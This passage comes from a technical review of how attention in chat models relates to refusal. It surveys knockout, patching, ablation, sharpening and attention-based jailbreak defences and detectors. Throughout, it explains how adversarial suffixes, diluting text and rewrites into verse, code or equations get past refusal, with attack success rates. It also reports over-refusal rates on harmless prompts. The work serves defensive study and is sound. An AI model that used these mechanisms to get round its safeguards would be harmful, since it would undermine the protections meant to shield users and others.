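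Lengths can't simply be added up over a span, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, therefore add the vectors first and measure how far their sum points in the direction of the layer's whole attention output:

$$D(S) = \frac{\langle c_S,\, y \rangle}{\lVert y \rVert^2}, \qquad c_S = \sum_{h} \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{nj}^{(h)}\, W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)}\, x_j$$

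Here $y$ is the attention output at the last token, summed over all heads and all tokens, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. They call $D$ the dominance score. Suppose the harmful span contributes the vector (3, 0), the template tokens (1, 2), and everything else (−2, 2). The total is (2, 4), with a squared length of 20, so the scores are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The span contributes the longest vector, but the template tokens account for more of the output.

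Dominance scores sum to 1 over the whole prompt, so they are easier to compare across formats than raw lengths. They do not show whether the output favours refusal. To measure how far the span's vectors push the model towards refusing, a researcher can replace $y$ in the formula with the refusal direction.

### When the rewrite has no matching span

Comparing attention rates requires both prompts to contain the same harmful span. Hu and colleagues designed the measure for prompts that keep the original request and add text around it. In the earlier recipe example, the equation doesn't contain the word "flour", so the word has no attention rate there. Treating the entire equation as the span would only measure the attention that did not go to the template and the sink, which is weak evidence of how the model handled the content.

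One solution is to match tokens by their role. Sorokoletova and colleagues had three judge models mark the words that carry the harmful content in each poem and each prose request, and refined this procedure until its labels fully agreed with human ones on 20 pairs. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses a similar idea, called a schema, for prompts of varying length. In sentences about how long an event lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject, although "Black Plague" has more tokens. Schemas need prompts with a similar overall structure. A poem may use another word for the same thing, but the harm in a formal restatement may lie in how several symbols relate, none of which is harmful alone, so a judge would have to label all of them or none.

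Every format does share the chat-template tokens. Researchers can compare how much attention these tokens give to each other or how much they give to the user's message, and they can compare their vectors directly. As with refusal rates, the comparison also needs harmless requests in the same format. For any measure $m$, the quantity of interest is then

$$\Delta = (m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmless}})_{\text{code}} - (m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmless}})_{\text{text}}$$

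Suppose that the template tokens get a share of 0.50 on harmful text and 0.35 on harmless text, but 0.62 on harmful code and 0.60 on harmless code. The share is higher in code, but the difference between harmful and harmless prompts falls from 0.15 to 0.02, so $\Delta$ is −0.13. A researcher who tested only harmful prompts would see only the rise from 0.50 to 0.62.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

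Even when prompts are perfectly matched, attention may not explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that it usually does not. They reasoned that if attention weights show why a model made a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on models that classified texts, answered questions and compared sentences. Most were BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top.

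For the first test, Jain and Wallace measured a word's importance by the gradient, which is how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in the word, and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. Attention agreed only weakly with these measures. Its average rank correlation with the gradient was 0.37 on film reviews, where 1 is perfect agreement, and only about 0.1 on posts about baseball and hockey. In a much simpler model that processes each word separately before averaging, the correlation was about 0.65 on both datasets. Jain and Wallace suspect that in a BiLSTM the vector at each word already contains information from the whole text, so the weight on that vector doesn't really apply to the word itself.

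For the second test, they kept the trained model fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. They often succeeded. In one negative film review, the model had put much of its weight on the word "waste", and its prediction stayed the same when they moved that weight to "was". Randomly shuffling the weights also had little effect in many cases. Detecting diabetes in medical notes was an exception, where a few words are strong evidence and moving attention away from them changed the positive predictions.

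Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the second test. They argued that a trained model computes its attention weights together with everything else, so weights inserted by hand, separately for each text, might never arise in a real model. They also pointed out that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

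"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. One gave every word the same attention weight. This barely reduced performance on the two news datasets, so attention contributed little there, and changing it could not show whether it explains the model's predictions. Another trained the same model from eight random starting points to measure how much attention varies by chance. It varied a good deal for negative cases in the diabetes data, which makes it less surprising that Jain and Wallace had found alternative weights for those cases.

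In the third test, a simple network that processes each word separately classified texts using attention weights taken from the BiLSTM. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with these weights and 0.863 with equal weights, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the weights contained useful information about which words matter. For the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to match the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the originals. They found such models, but for most datasets the weights could not be made to differ as much as the hand-inserted ones had. When the simple network used these models' weights, its score on film reviews fell to 0.700.

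Despite their titles, the two papers partly agree. Wiegreffe and Pinter call an explanation plausible if it makes sense to a person, and faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its output. They confirmed that models with different attention can make the same predictions, and they warn against treating attention as the one faithful explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the debate mostly concerned simple BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism. Chat models have hundreds of heads or more, and their vectors also mix information from many tokens. Jain and Wallace suspected that such mixing caused the weak correlations they found, and that reason applies to chat models at least as much.

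An attention pattern can also reliably predict behaviour without causing it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training strings fitted two rules equally well, one that requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and one that also requires correct nesting. The string ")(" satisfies only the first. The models' attention on ordinary strings predicted which rule they would follow on strings where the rules disagree. But removing the heads that produced these patterns showed that some had made the models less likely to follow the rule they predicted. A reliable predictor may be enough for a system that flags suspicious prompts, but attention can explain refusal only if it also affects whether the model refuses.

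### Attention knockout

The most direct test is to block attention and see how the model's output changes. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout to do this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They choose a token $r$ and an earlier token $c$, and set the matching score between them to $-\infty$ in every head of several neighbouring layers. The softmax turns this score into a weight of exactly 0, so $r$ cannot receive anything directly from $c$ in those layers.

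They tested this on two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 factual prompts for each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple". Blocking the last token's attention to the subject (here "Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words in earlier layers cut that probability by 35% to 45%. So the last token first took in what was being asked, then the information about the subject. A single table of attention weights could not have shown both this order and its effect on the answer.

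To study refusal, a researcher can block attention from the template tokens to part of the prompt and count how often the model switches between refusing and answering. Ben-Tov and colleagues use this flip rate. A high rate shows that information taking this route matters for refusal on these prompts. A low rate is much less conclusive, because the same information may already have reached the template tokens through another token in an earlier layer.

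Knockout also increases all the remaining weights, because they must still sum to 1. If the head in the earlier example can't attend to "Cats", its weight on "chase" rises from 0.090 to 0.269 and its weight on "mice" from 0.245 to 0.731. Some of the change in output may come from these increases. Blocking an equal number of unrelated tokens gives an idea of how large this effect is.

### Activation patching

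Activation patching replaces a value inside the model with the value from another prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves its internal vectors, then runs the second to see its normal answer, "Rome". The researcher then runs the second prompt again with one vector replaced by its counterpart from the first. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that vector contains enough information about the landmark to shift the answer.

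The result of activation patching depends on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that patching between "The Colosseum is in" and its Italian translation finds where the model stores the language of the prompt, and may miss the part that recalls the fact. Likewise, patching between a text and a code version of one request mostly finds where the model represents the format. To find where it represents harm in code, a researcher has to patch between a harmful and a harmless request that are both in code. Patching also requires corresponding positions in the two prompts, and only the template tokens reliably correspond across formats.

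The direction of the patch matters as well. Call the run that shows the behaviour, such as a refusal, the clean run, and the one that does not the corrupted run. Copying from clean to corrupted tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying from corrupted to clean tests whether it is necessary to keep it. Suppose that refusal depends on two components, A and B, and the researcher patches only A:

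| Refusal requires | Clean A into corrupted run | Corrupted A into clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Still no refusal | Refusal disappears |
| A or B | Refusal returns | Still refuses |

Patching in only one direction would miss the role of A in one of the two cases. A component can also be sufficient only because it has already collected the results of many earlier ones. For example, if patching the residual stream at the template tokens restores refusal, that doesn't show that attention in that layer caused the refusal. Patching only the attention output there helps isolate that layer's attention contribution.

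Heimersheim and Nanda also warn about how researchers measure the effect of a patch. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. A yes-or-no measure such as refusal is even coarser, because a component that moves the model halfway towards refusing appears to do nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the difference between two logits, such as those of a token that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer. This difference can mislead if a patch only damages the model and makes its favoured token less likely, so researchers also need to check the individual logits.

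### Head ablation

Ablation removes a component's output, usually by replacing it with zeros or its average over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly better, because a vector of zeros has no special meaning in the model and may be unlike anything it normally produces. If ablating a head weakens refusal, the head was necessary for part of it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews how this method replaced merely inspecting attention maps. In an early study it describes, Michel and colleagues removed each of BERT's 144 heads in turn and found that most contributed little, and that the heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important.

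A head may be important even if removing it has a weak effect, because other heads may take over its function. In one experiment that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, these backup components made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 10 to a logit would lower the logit by only 3. Two heads with the same function may both look unimportant until the researcher removes them together.

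A strong effect from ablating heads can be ambiguous, because removing many heads can damage the model in general, and it may stop refusing only because it no longer produces sensible text. A convincing study therefore also removes an equal number of random heads and checks that the model still handles harmless tasks. Ablation alone also doesn't show what a head reacted to. A head may be necessary for refusal because it detects harmful words, or because it helps to write any polite opening sentence.

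### Attributing the output to its parts

The methods so far each require a separate run of the model for every component that they test. Direct logit attribution needs only one run for all of them. It relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum, so the final difference between two logits is, apart from a normalising step, also a sum:

$$z_{\text{refuse}} - z_{\text{comply}} = (w_{\text{refuse}} - w_{\text{comply}}) \cdot \Big( x^{(0)} + \sum_{l} a^{(l)} + \sum_{l} m^{(l)} \Big)$$

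Here $x^{(0)}$ is the embedding of the last token, $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ are what attention and the MLP layer add to it in layer $l$, and each $w$ is the vector the model uses to compute one token's logit. If attention adds 1 to the difference and the MLP layers add 4, the refusal comes mostly from the MLP layers by this measure. But the attribution counts only direct effects, so it may assign nothing to a head that carried the harmful content to the last token, where an MLP layer turned it into a refusal.

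Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compare attention across prompt forms by combining attribution with intervention. They measure how each attention or MLP update changes the balance between sets of refusing and complying tokens, and subtract the change on harmless prompts. Then they alter the attention output in earlier layers and reset the later MLP updates to their original values, which shows how much of the alteration's effect had passed through those MLP layers.

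Subtracting the values measured on harmless prompts is essential. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) compared the outputs of individual components with the refusal direction. MLP layers generally pointed towards refusal on both harmful and harmless prompts, while several attention heads did so only on harmful ones. Ranking components by alignment alone would therefore have favoured the MLP layers, whereas ranking them by the difference in alignment between harmful and harmless prompts favours attention heads.

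Integrated gradients trace the output back to the input tokens instead of to the model's components. For an output score $F$, such as the logit difference above, the method starts from a neutral baseline $x'$ and moves in small steps to the actual input $x$. It adds up the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_k = (x_k - x'_k) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_k}\, dt$$

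Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 2, the ordinary gradient is 0, which would suggest that the input has no influence. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 give the input a value of 1, which is the difference it made to the score. With several inputs, the values add up to the total change in the score. In a language model, $x$ consists of the token embeddings, and summing the values within each token's embedding gives one number per token.

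These numbers cover every route from a token to the output, through all heads and MLP layers, which attention weights do not. *The elephant in the interpretability room* makes a similar argument, recommending such saliency methods over attention for finding out which input words mattered. However, the result depends on the choice of baseline, and the intermediate steps are mixtures of embeddings that correspond to no real text. For a request restated as an equation, the method would still give every symbol a number, but a high number on an equals sign could reflect either the harmful meaning of the whole equation or just the fact that the prompt is mathematics. Distinguishing the two would again require the same equation with harmless content as a control.

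## Does attention leave the harmful words when refusal fails, and does restoring it help?

When researchers add text around a harmful request and the model answers instead of refusing, attention to the request usually falls. Refusal may fail because too little information about the harm reaches the tokens where the answer begins. But attention weights sum to 1, so other tokens gain the weight that the request loses, and their text may itself push the model towards answering. A fall in attention is consistent with both explanations. Experiments that change attention inside the model are better at separating them, but most published ones still rule out neither.

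### Attention Slipping

Hu and colleagues call this fall Attention Slipping. In Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, they added 60 tokens after each of 100 harmful requests and used an existing attack method to revise those tokens over 2,000 steps. In Gemma, the median attention rate of the request across all layers and heads fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 over those steps. The other three models showed the same pattern.

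The added text had 60 tokens throughout, so the drop from 0.8 to 0.3 must come from its wording rather than its length. Length can explain at most the drop from 1 to 0.8, which happened before the attack method revised anything. The revised tokens can take attention weight away from the request by matching the last token's query better than the tokens they replaced, even if the request matches that query as well as before.

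The researchers then took finished attack prompts and replaced 12.5%, 25%, 50% or all of the added text with the placeholder "x", which removes the wording but keeps the length roughly the same. When they left more of the original wording in place, the attention rate was lower and the attack succeeded more often. This held in all four models and for three quite different kinds of added text, including one that comes entirely before the request.

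This is good evidence that attention to the request and refusal fall together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other, because replacing words also removes any instructions they contain. The same problem applies to Hu and colleagues' results for two older defences. SmoothLLM randomly alters several copies of the prompt, and Token Highlighter weakens the embeddings of tokens that seem to drive the harmful answer. Stronger settings of either defence raised the attention rate and lowered attack success, but they also damaged the added text more.

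*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) compared averaged attention maps for jailbreaks and harmless prompts in three chat models. The maps differed consistently, but only in limited parts of the pattern, which suggests that the shift in attention is fairly specific. Some of these differences may reflect topic or length, since the two sets contain different prompts.

### Diluting a harmful text with harmless text

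One way to separate the two explanations is to surround the harmful words with text that doesn't ask for anything. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) did this with guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe and often run alongside a chat model. They placed short unsafe texts inside neutral Wikipedia passages and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. The guard models detected 76% of the unsafe texts at the shortest length and 25% at the longest.

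As a control, the researchers filled inputs of the same lengths with repeated copies of the unsafe text. Detection fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss in the main test came from dilution rather than length.

In six of the guard models, Chen and colleagues measured attention from the last input token, where the model produces its verdict. The longest texts were 128 times as long as the shortest, but the unsafe words' share of attention fell only by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. Some heads still gave the unsafe words far more weight per token than the surrounding text, yet the models missed most of the unsafe texts. For these models, the absolute share of attention seems to matter more than whether a head can still pick out the unsafe words.

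The attention share also correlated with detection after the researchers statistically removed the effect of length (0.56, across 48 combinations of model and length). To test whether attention causes detection, they made two kinds of change:

| Change | Effect on detection of unsafe texts |
|---|---|
| Hide everything except the unsafe text | +22.5 points |
| Keep an equal amount of random neutral text instead | −23.8 points |
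| Multiply attention to the unsafe text by 2 in selected heads | +1.5 points |
| Multiply it by 4 | +3.8 points |
| Multiply it by 8 | +6.4 points |
| Multiply it in the same number of random heads | −0.3 to −0.1 points |

The selected heads were the 5% that most consistently favoured the unsafe text at every length. Larger increases in their attention had larger effects, while increasing attention in random heads had almost none, as expected if lost attention causes missed detection. But even the largest increase recovered less than a third of the improvement from giving the models only the unsafe text. Either lost attention in these heads is one of several causes, or the intervention did not fully restore it. Guard models only classify text, so the result may not carry over to chat models, which have to choose between refusing and answering.

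### Blocking attention to the added text

Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 prompts in which added text had led a chat model, Gemma 2 2B, to answer a harmful request. They used attention knockout to stop the chat-template tokens from attending to the added text in any layer. Nearly all the attacks then failed and the model refused. When the researchers stopped other tokens, such as the opening words of the answer, from attending to the added text, the attacks failed only occasionally.

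The template tokens help determine the first token of the answer, so the block might have worked only by changing that token. To check, the researchers fixed the first token as a space, punctuation or a word of agreement. The attacks still nearly always failed.

They also ran the reverse experiment on 300 pairs of prompts, each containing a successful and a failed attack with the same request. When they copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful prompt into the failed one, the model gave a harmful answer in most pairs. The information that attention brought from the prompt to the template tokens was therefore necessary for these attacks to succeed and usually sufficient.

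Their dominance scores show that, in a typical successful attack, the request's contribution to the last template token began to fade after layer 7 and almost vanished, while the added text supplied nearly all of the attention output in some later layers. Across 30 requests, successful attack texts contributed at least 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, such as a historical fact or an instruction about formatting.

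Added texts with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests (rank correlation 0.55 in layer 20). This held even among prompts that the model refused, so high dominance is not just a side effect of the model being about to answer.

These results show that the added text acts through attention, but not whether it does so by drawing attention away from the request or by pushing the model towards answering. Blocking attention to the added text removes any such push and also returns its share of the weights to the remaining tokens, including the request, so refusal should return under either explanation. The copied attention outputs are ambiguous in the same way, because they combine a strong contribution from the added text with a weak one from the request.

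A control experiment in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) gives another reason not to treat the return of refusal as proof that a missing harm signal was restored. The experiment concerned an attack that acts on the start of the answer and leaves the request unchanged. Replacing the model's internal state at that point with the average state from harmful prompts restored refusal in 100% of cases, but so did using the average state from harmless prompts. Overwriting the state was therefore enough to break the attack, whichever average was used. A more selective test added only a direction associated with harm. In one setting, this restored refusal in 33% of cases, against 16% for a random direction of the same size.

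*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) found a strong harm signal at the request itself, even when the signal had weakened by the start of the answer. A small contribution at the template tokens therefore does not mean that the model failed to detect the harm.

### Sharpening attention

If refusal fails because attention is spread away from the request, concentrating attention might restore it. Hu and colleagues tried this with attention sharpening, which divides every matching score by a temperature $T$ below 1 before the softmax. With $s_{ij}$ for the score between tokens $i$ and $j$, the new weights on the prompt are

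$$\alpha'_{ij} = A_i\,\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/T)}{\sum_{m \in \text{prompt}} \exp(s_{im}/T)}$$

where $A_i$ is the total weight that token $i$ gave to the prompt before the change. Sharpening leaves this total alone and redistributes it in favour of the tokens with the highest scores.

It does not favour the harmful tokens as such. Take a head that divides its attention between one token of the request and one token of the added text:

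| Score of request token | Score of added token | Request's share at T = 1 | Request's share at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Sharpening widens any existing gap between the head's attention to the request and its attention to the added text. When the head attends more to the added text, the request loses more than half of the little attention it had.

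Hu and colleagues acknowledge that sharpening could lower the attack success rate in two ways. It may concentrate attention on the request and trigger a refusal, or concentrate it on the added text, so that the model loses track of the request and cannot give a relevant harmful answer. Only a refusal supports the idea that models fail to refuse because they lose attention to the request. The main results do not distinguish these outcomes, because the classifier only judged whether an answer was harmful, and both refusals and irrelevant answers count as harmless.

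The researchers tested the method on attack prompts that had already succeeded against each model, so the success rate without a defence was 100%. With sharpening, it averaged 51%, ranging from 28% for Gemma 2 to 75% for Mistral. On 805 ordinary instructions, a GPT-4 judge preferred the sharpened models' answers to those of an older OpenAI model 80.7% of the time, down from 83.2% without sharpening. Lower temperatures stopped more attacks but made ordinary answers worse. Token Highlighter did about as well overall, with 48% attack success and a smaller loss of quality.

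Starting from prompts that had all succeeded probably makes any defence look more effective than it is, since some attacks depend on exact details of the model and would fail after almost any change to it. In a fairer test, the attack method could adapt to the sharpened model. Average attack success was 42% without sharpening, 34% at a temperature of 0.4 and 23% at 0.2. Most of the improvement came from the models that were easier to attack. Attack success fell from 63% to 11% for Qwen2.5, but only from 11% to 9% for Llama 3.1.

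Ben-Tov and colleagues got a similar benefit from nearly the opposite change. They selected the 1% of contributions from the user's message to the template tokens that had the largest attention weights, and reduced each to a tenth of its size. Attack success fell from 60% to 9% in Gemma 2 2B, to 16% in Qwen2.5 1.5B and to 24% in Llama 3.1 8B. Scores for general knowledge and ordinary instructions fell by at most about 2 points.

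Sharpening, which increases the largest weights, and this suppression, which makes them count for less, both stopped many attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. These results do not contradict each other, because the two studies used different prompts and changed attention at different tokens. They could also have the same explanation. If the added text holds the largest weights, as the dominance scores suggest, suppression would weaken its effect directly, while sharpening would leave the model too little of the request to answer. In that case, sharpening would work without restoring attention to the harmful words.

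### Raising the weight on the request

A more direct test is to increase attention to the request and nothing else. Li, Jiang and Wei (2025), in *DETAM*, do this in selected heads. To choose the heads, they calculate a score for each head on each prompt:

$$S = \frac{\bar{\alpha}(\text{request}) - \bar{\alpha}(\text{added text})}{\bar{\alpha}(\text{request})}$$

Here $\bar{\alpha}$ is the average weight per token. A head that gives the request 0.02 per token and the added text 0.01 has a score of 0.5. If the weights are swapped, the score is −1. The researchers average each head's score separately over the prompts the model refused and those it answered, then select the heads whose two averages differ greatly.

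A language model first picks out the words in each new prompt that state what the user really wants. DETAM then raises the attention weights on those words in the selected heads while the model writes the first few tokens of its answer. Across five attack methods, average attack success fell from 46.0% to 1.2% in Llama 2 7B, and from 81.8% to 4.0% in Vicuna 13B, a related model without specific safety training. Any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a successful attack. Under an AI judge's stricter standard, the rates fell from 31.8% to 0.8% in Llama and from 61.6% to 2.2% in Vicuna.

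The method worked less well on 200 varied prompts based on attacks by real users. Measured by the phrase count, attack success on these prompts fell from 18.5% to 10% for Llama 2 and from 76.5% to 26.5% for Vicuna.

The defence also raised Llama 2's rate of wrong refusals from 32.0% to 66.4% on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Two rival defences reached about 78%. On a harder set of the same kind, however, the defence lowered wrong refusals from 92.3% to 85.7%. The rise on XSTest suggests that extra attention makes the model react more strongly to alarming words whether or not the request is harmful. This supports a causal link between attention and refusal, but adding attention is a poor way to make a model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that mention harm.

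It is also unclear how much the choice of heads matters. Li and colleagues applied DETAM to Llama 3 8B against one attack that succeeded 96% of the time. Attack success fell to 4% with heads they had identified in Llama 2 and to 22% with the same number of random heads, so random heads achieved about four fifths of the reduction. In the guard models, however, random heads had no effect. Extra attention to the request may help in almost any head of a chat model, or this attack may fail after many kinds of interference. Raising the attention weights on random words of the prompt, in the same heads, would help distinguish these possibilities.

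When DETAM modified too many heads, the model began to write incoherent text. This text counted as a successful attack under the phrase count because it contained no refusal. In the sharpening study, by contrast, an incoherent answer would count in favour of the defence.

Li and colleagues ran the same attack prompts with two system prompts, one telling the model it was a helpful assistant and the other that it was a safe one. With the safety prompt, the harmful request received noticeably more attention in the five most sensitive heads. System prompts can therefore shift attention and refusal in the same direction, though they may also affect refusal in other ways.

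### Pruning attention layers

In an earlier study, *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) altered attention indirectly by deleting 10%, 20% or 30% of the connections in the attention layers of three models with 7 billion parameters. They deleted the connections they judged least important, based on each connection's strength and the size of its typical input, and did not retrain the models. They then placed 225 harmful tasks inside each of ten existing jailbreak texts.

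Llama 2 refused most often with 20% of its connections removed, which raised its refusal rate by an average of 8.5% across five kinds of harm. With 30% removed, it refused less often than the original model. Vicuna improved moderately and Mistral hardly changed. Ordinary abilities declined little at the 20% level. Llama 2's score fell from 48.3% to 47.5% on a broad knowledge test and from 19.7% to 18.2% on school arithmetic.

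Hasan and colleagues found that the pruned Llama 2 had lower attention entropy, meaning that its attention was more concentrated. They also introduced a measure called IgnoreJailbreak. With $R$ for the tokens of the harmful task, it is

$$\text{IgnoreJailbreak} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R}\ \sum_{j \in R,\, j \le i} \alpha_{ij}}{\sum_{i \in R}\ \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}}$$

with both sums also running over all prompts, layers and heads. The measure gives the share of the harmful tokens' attention that goes to other harmful tokens or to themselves. Like refusal, it peaked at 20% pruning.

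Two curves that peak together over four pruning levels are only weak evidence of a connection. IgnoreJailbreak measures how the request's tokens attend to each other, and omits how the template tokens attend to the request, which matters most for refusal. It also can't reflect text that comes after the request, because tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. Pruning changes what the heads copy as well as where they attend, and Hasan and colleagues credit a general effect, that a simpler model handles unfamiliar prompts better.

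The benefit also depended on the requests. When the researchers put different harmful requests into the same ten texts, the original Llama 2 already refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts, and the 20% pruned version refused only seven more. The study is mainly of historical interest because it was early to link sharper attention with refusal.

### Detecting attacks from attention

Attention could help detect an attack even if it does not cause refusal to fail. *AttentionDefense* (Siska and Sankaran, 2025) trains a classifier on how much attention a small model gives to each token of its system prompt as it produces the first token of its answer. This approach assumes that a jailbreak draws the model away from its system prompt. The classifier uses only the last layer, and it measures attention to the system prompt, not to the harmful words.

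The researchers compared the detector with GPT-4 as a judge and with classifiers that read text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning. They set each detector so that more than 99% of its alarms were correct. The table gives each detector's F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of attacks it catches.

| Detector | Known attacks | New attacks |
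|---|---|---|
| Attention in Phi-2 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Attention in Phi-3.5-mini | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI text embeddings | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 before safety training | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 after safety training | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Attention in Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, was as useful for detecting new attacks as known ones, which is attention's main advantage over embeddings. At this precision, an F1 score of 0.86 means the detector caught about three quarters of the attacks.

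False alarms could be a bigger problem in ordinary use than in this test. The harmless prompts were 2,000 factual questions of the kind people type into a search engine, which look nothing like the long and elaborate attack texts, so the classifier may have learned to recognise any unusual prompt. Attacks also made up more than a fifth of the new-attack test, where four false alarms among the 2,000 harmless questions (0.2%) would meet the 99% standard. If only one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, the same classifier would raise about two false alarms for every 0.76 attacks it caught, so nearly three quarters of its alarms would be wrong.

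Phi-2 also has no safety training and declined only 8% of the new attacks. Phi-3.5-mini, which is safety-trained, declined or softened its answers to 41%, but Siska and Sankaran found no clear signal in its attention to the system prompt. The detector therefore worked best in the model that rarely refused, so it does little to explain why safety-trained models stop refusing. It also needs new training data whenever the system prompt changes.

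A more recent defence uses attention entropy to decide when to intervene. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure the entropy in one layer while the model reads the end of the prompt, and use this as the baseline for that prompt. As the model writes its answer, they track how far entropy rises above the baseline and combine the recent values into a running signal. The stronger the signal, the more they shrink the update that the layer adds to the residual stream, and a strong enough signal reverses the update.

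The results are the best of any defence in this group. Across seven kinds of attack, Llama 3.1 8B resisted 97.0% of attacks, up from 38.1%, and wrongly refused 1.4% of harmless but sensitive requests, down from 5.6%. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B also improved on both measures. Results for other models were more mixed. Gemma 3 4B resisted 63.3% of attacks, up from 42.7%, but its wrong refusals rose from 8.7% to 11.7%. Wrong refusals by Qwen3 14B rose from 2.9% to 7.4%.

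Without the baseline, Llama 3.1 still resisted 93.7% of attacks but wrongly refused 77.8% of the harmless requests. Removing the accumulation over time had a similar effect, with 83.4% wrong refusals. Some harmless prompts produce widely spread attention and some harmful ones do not, so the raw level of entropy is a poor indicator of harm. Even with the baseline, harmless answers can produce a lasting rise in entropy, so Dang and colleagues describe their signal as a control for the intervention rather than a label of harmfulness.

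To choose the layer, they checked how well entropy separates plain-text harmful requests from harmless prompts, and in some layers it separated them nearly perfectly. But the harmless prompts were all school mathematics problems, so entropy may have separated the two sets by subject or style rather than by harm.

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) found a related weakness in a detector that tracks entropy changes inside the model. Harmful prompts were associated with a downward entropy trend in Llama and Qwen3 but an upward one in Gemma, and the separation between harmful and harmless prompts dropped significantly on the study's most difficult set of harmless prompts. A rule that works for one model or test set may therefore fail on another.

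TERM's success is also little evidence about whether restoring attention helps, because TERM does not move attention back to the request. It uses spread-out attention as a useful trigger, then changes the chosen layer's entire update, including the output of the MLP. When Dang and colleagues allowed the update to shrink but not to reverse, Llama 3.1 resisted only 41.7% of attacks, barely more than with no defence.

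### Requests that stay intact

All the measurements of attention to harmful words require someone to mark those words. Hu and colleagues follow the original request through each version of the prompt, DETAM has to find the user's real aim before it raises any attention weights, and IgnoreJailbreak needs the position of every harmful token. Marking the words works because the attacks mostly keep a harmful sentence that the model would refuse on its own, and add text that competes with it for attention.

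A request rewritten as verse, an equation or a program may contain no such sentence. TERM comes closest to testing this case, since one of its seven attacks encodes requests in a cipher. Llama 3.1 resisted none of these prompts without the defence and 99% with it. But TERM measures only how widely attention spreads, not which tokens receive it, so the result does not show whether the model gave little attention to the harmful content or attended to it without recognising it.

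## What happens to attention when the request is rewritten as verse, mathematics or code?

Rewriting a harmful request changes a model's attention pattern, but the measured changes poorly predict whether the model will refuse. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a token-level comparison of attention on the same harmful requests in plain text, mathematics and code. The closest study compared attention on the same requests in prose and verse. For code, researchers have measured what attention heads contribute to the answer, rather than which tokens they attend to. For mathematics, they have measured how much individual words influence the answer, in problems that are harmless apart from their wording.

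### Prose and verse

The idea that literary form weakens refusal by changing attention is recent. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (January 2026), Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues proposed recording a model's attention on literary versions of harmful requests and on ordinary versions with the same aim. They thought the attention patterns might differ substantially but did not test this. They also warned that one attention head may respond to several unrelated features.

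Sorokoletova and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, then compared 1,197 prose requests from AILuminate with 1,200 corresponding poems written by a language model, DeepSeek-R1. They gave both sets to Qwen3 14B with its reasoning mode switched off. It gave harmful answers to 125 of the prose requests (10.44%) and 563 of the poems (46.92%). DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the three models that judged the answers, but people checked the labels.

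These numbers allow two comparisons. The first is between prose and verse. The second is between prompts in the same format that led to safe answers and those that led to unsafe ones. Verse suits the second comparison well because the poems divide almost evenly between the two groups. If verse defeats refusal by changing attention, both comparisons should show a difference.

### From eight million weights to 72 features

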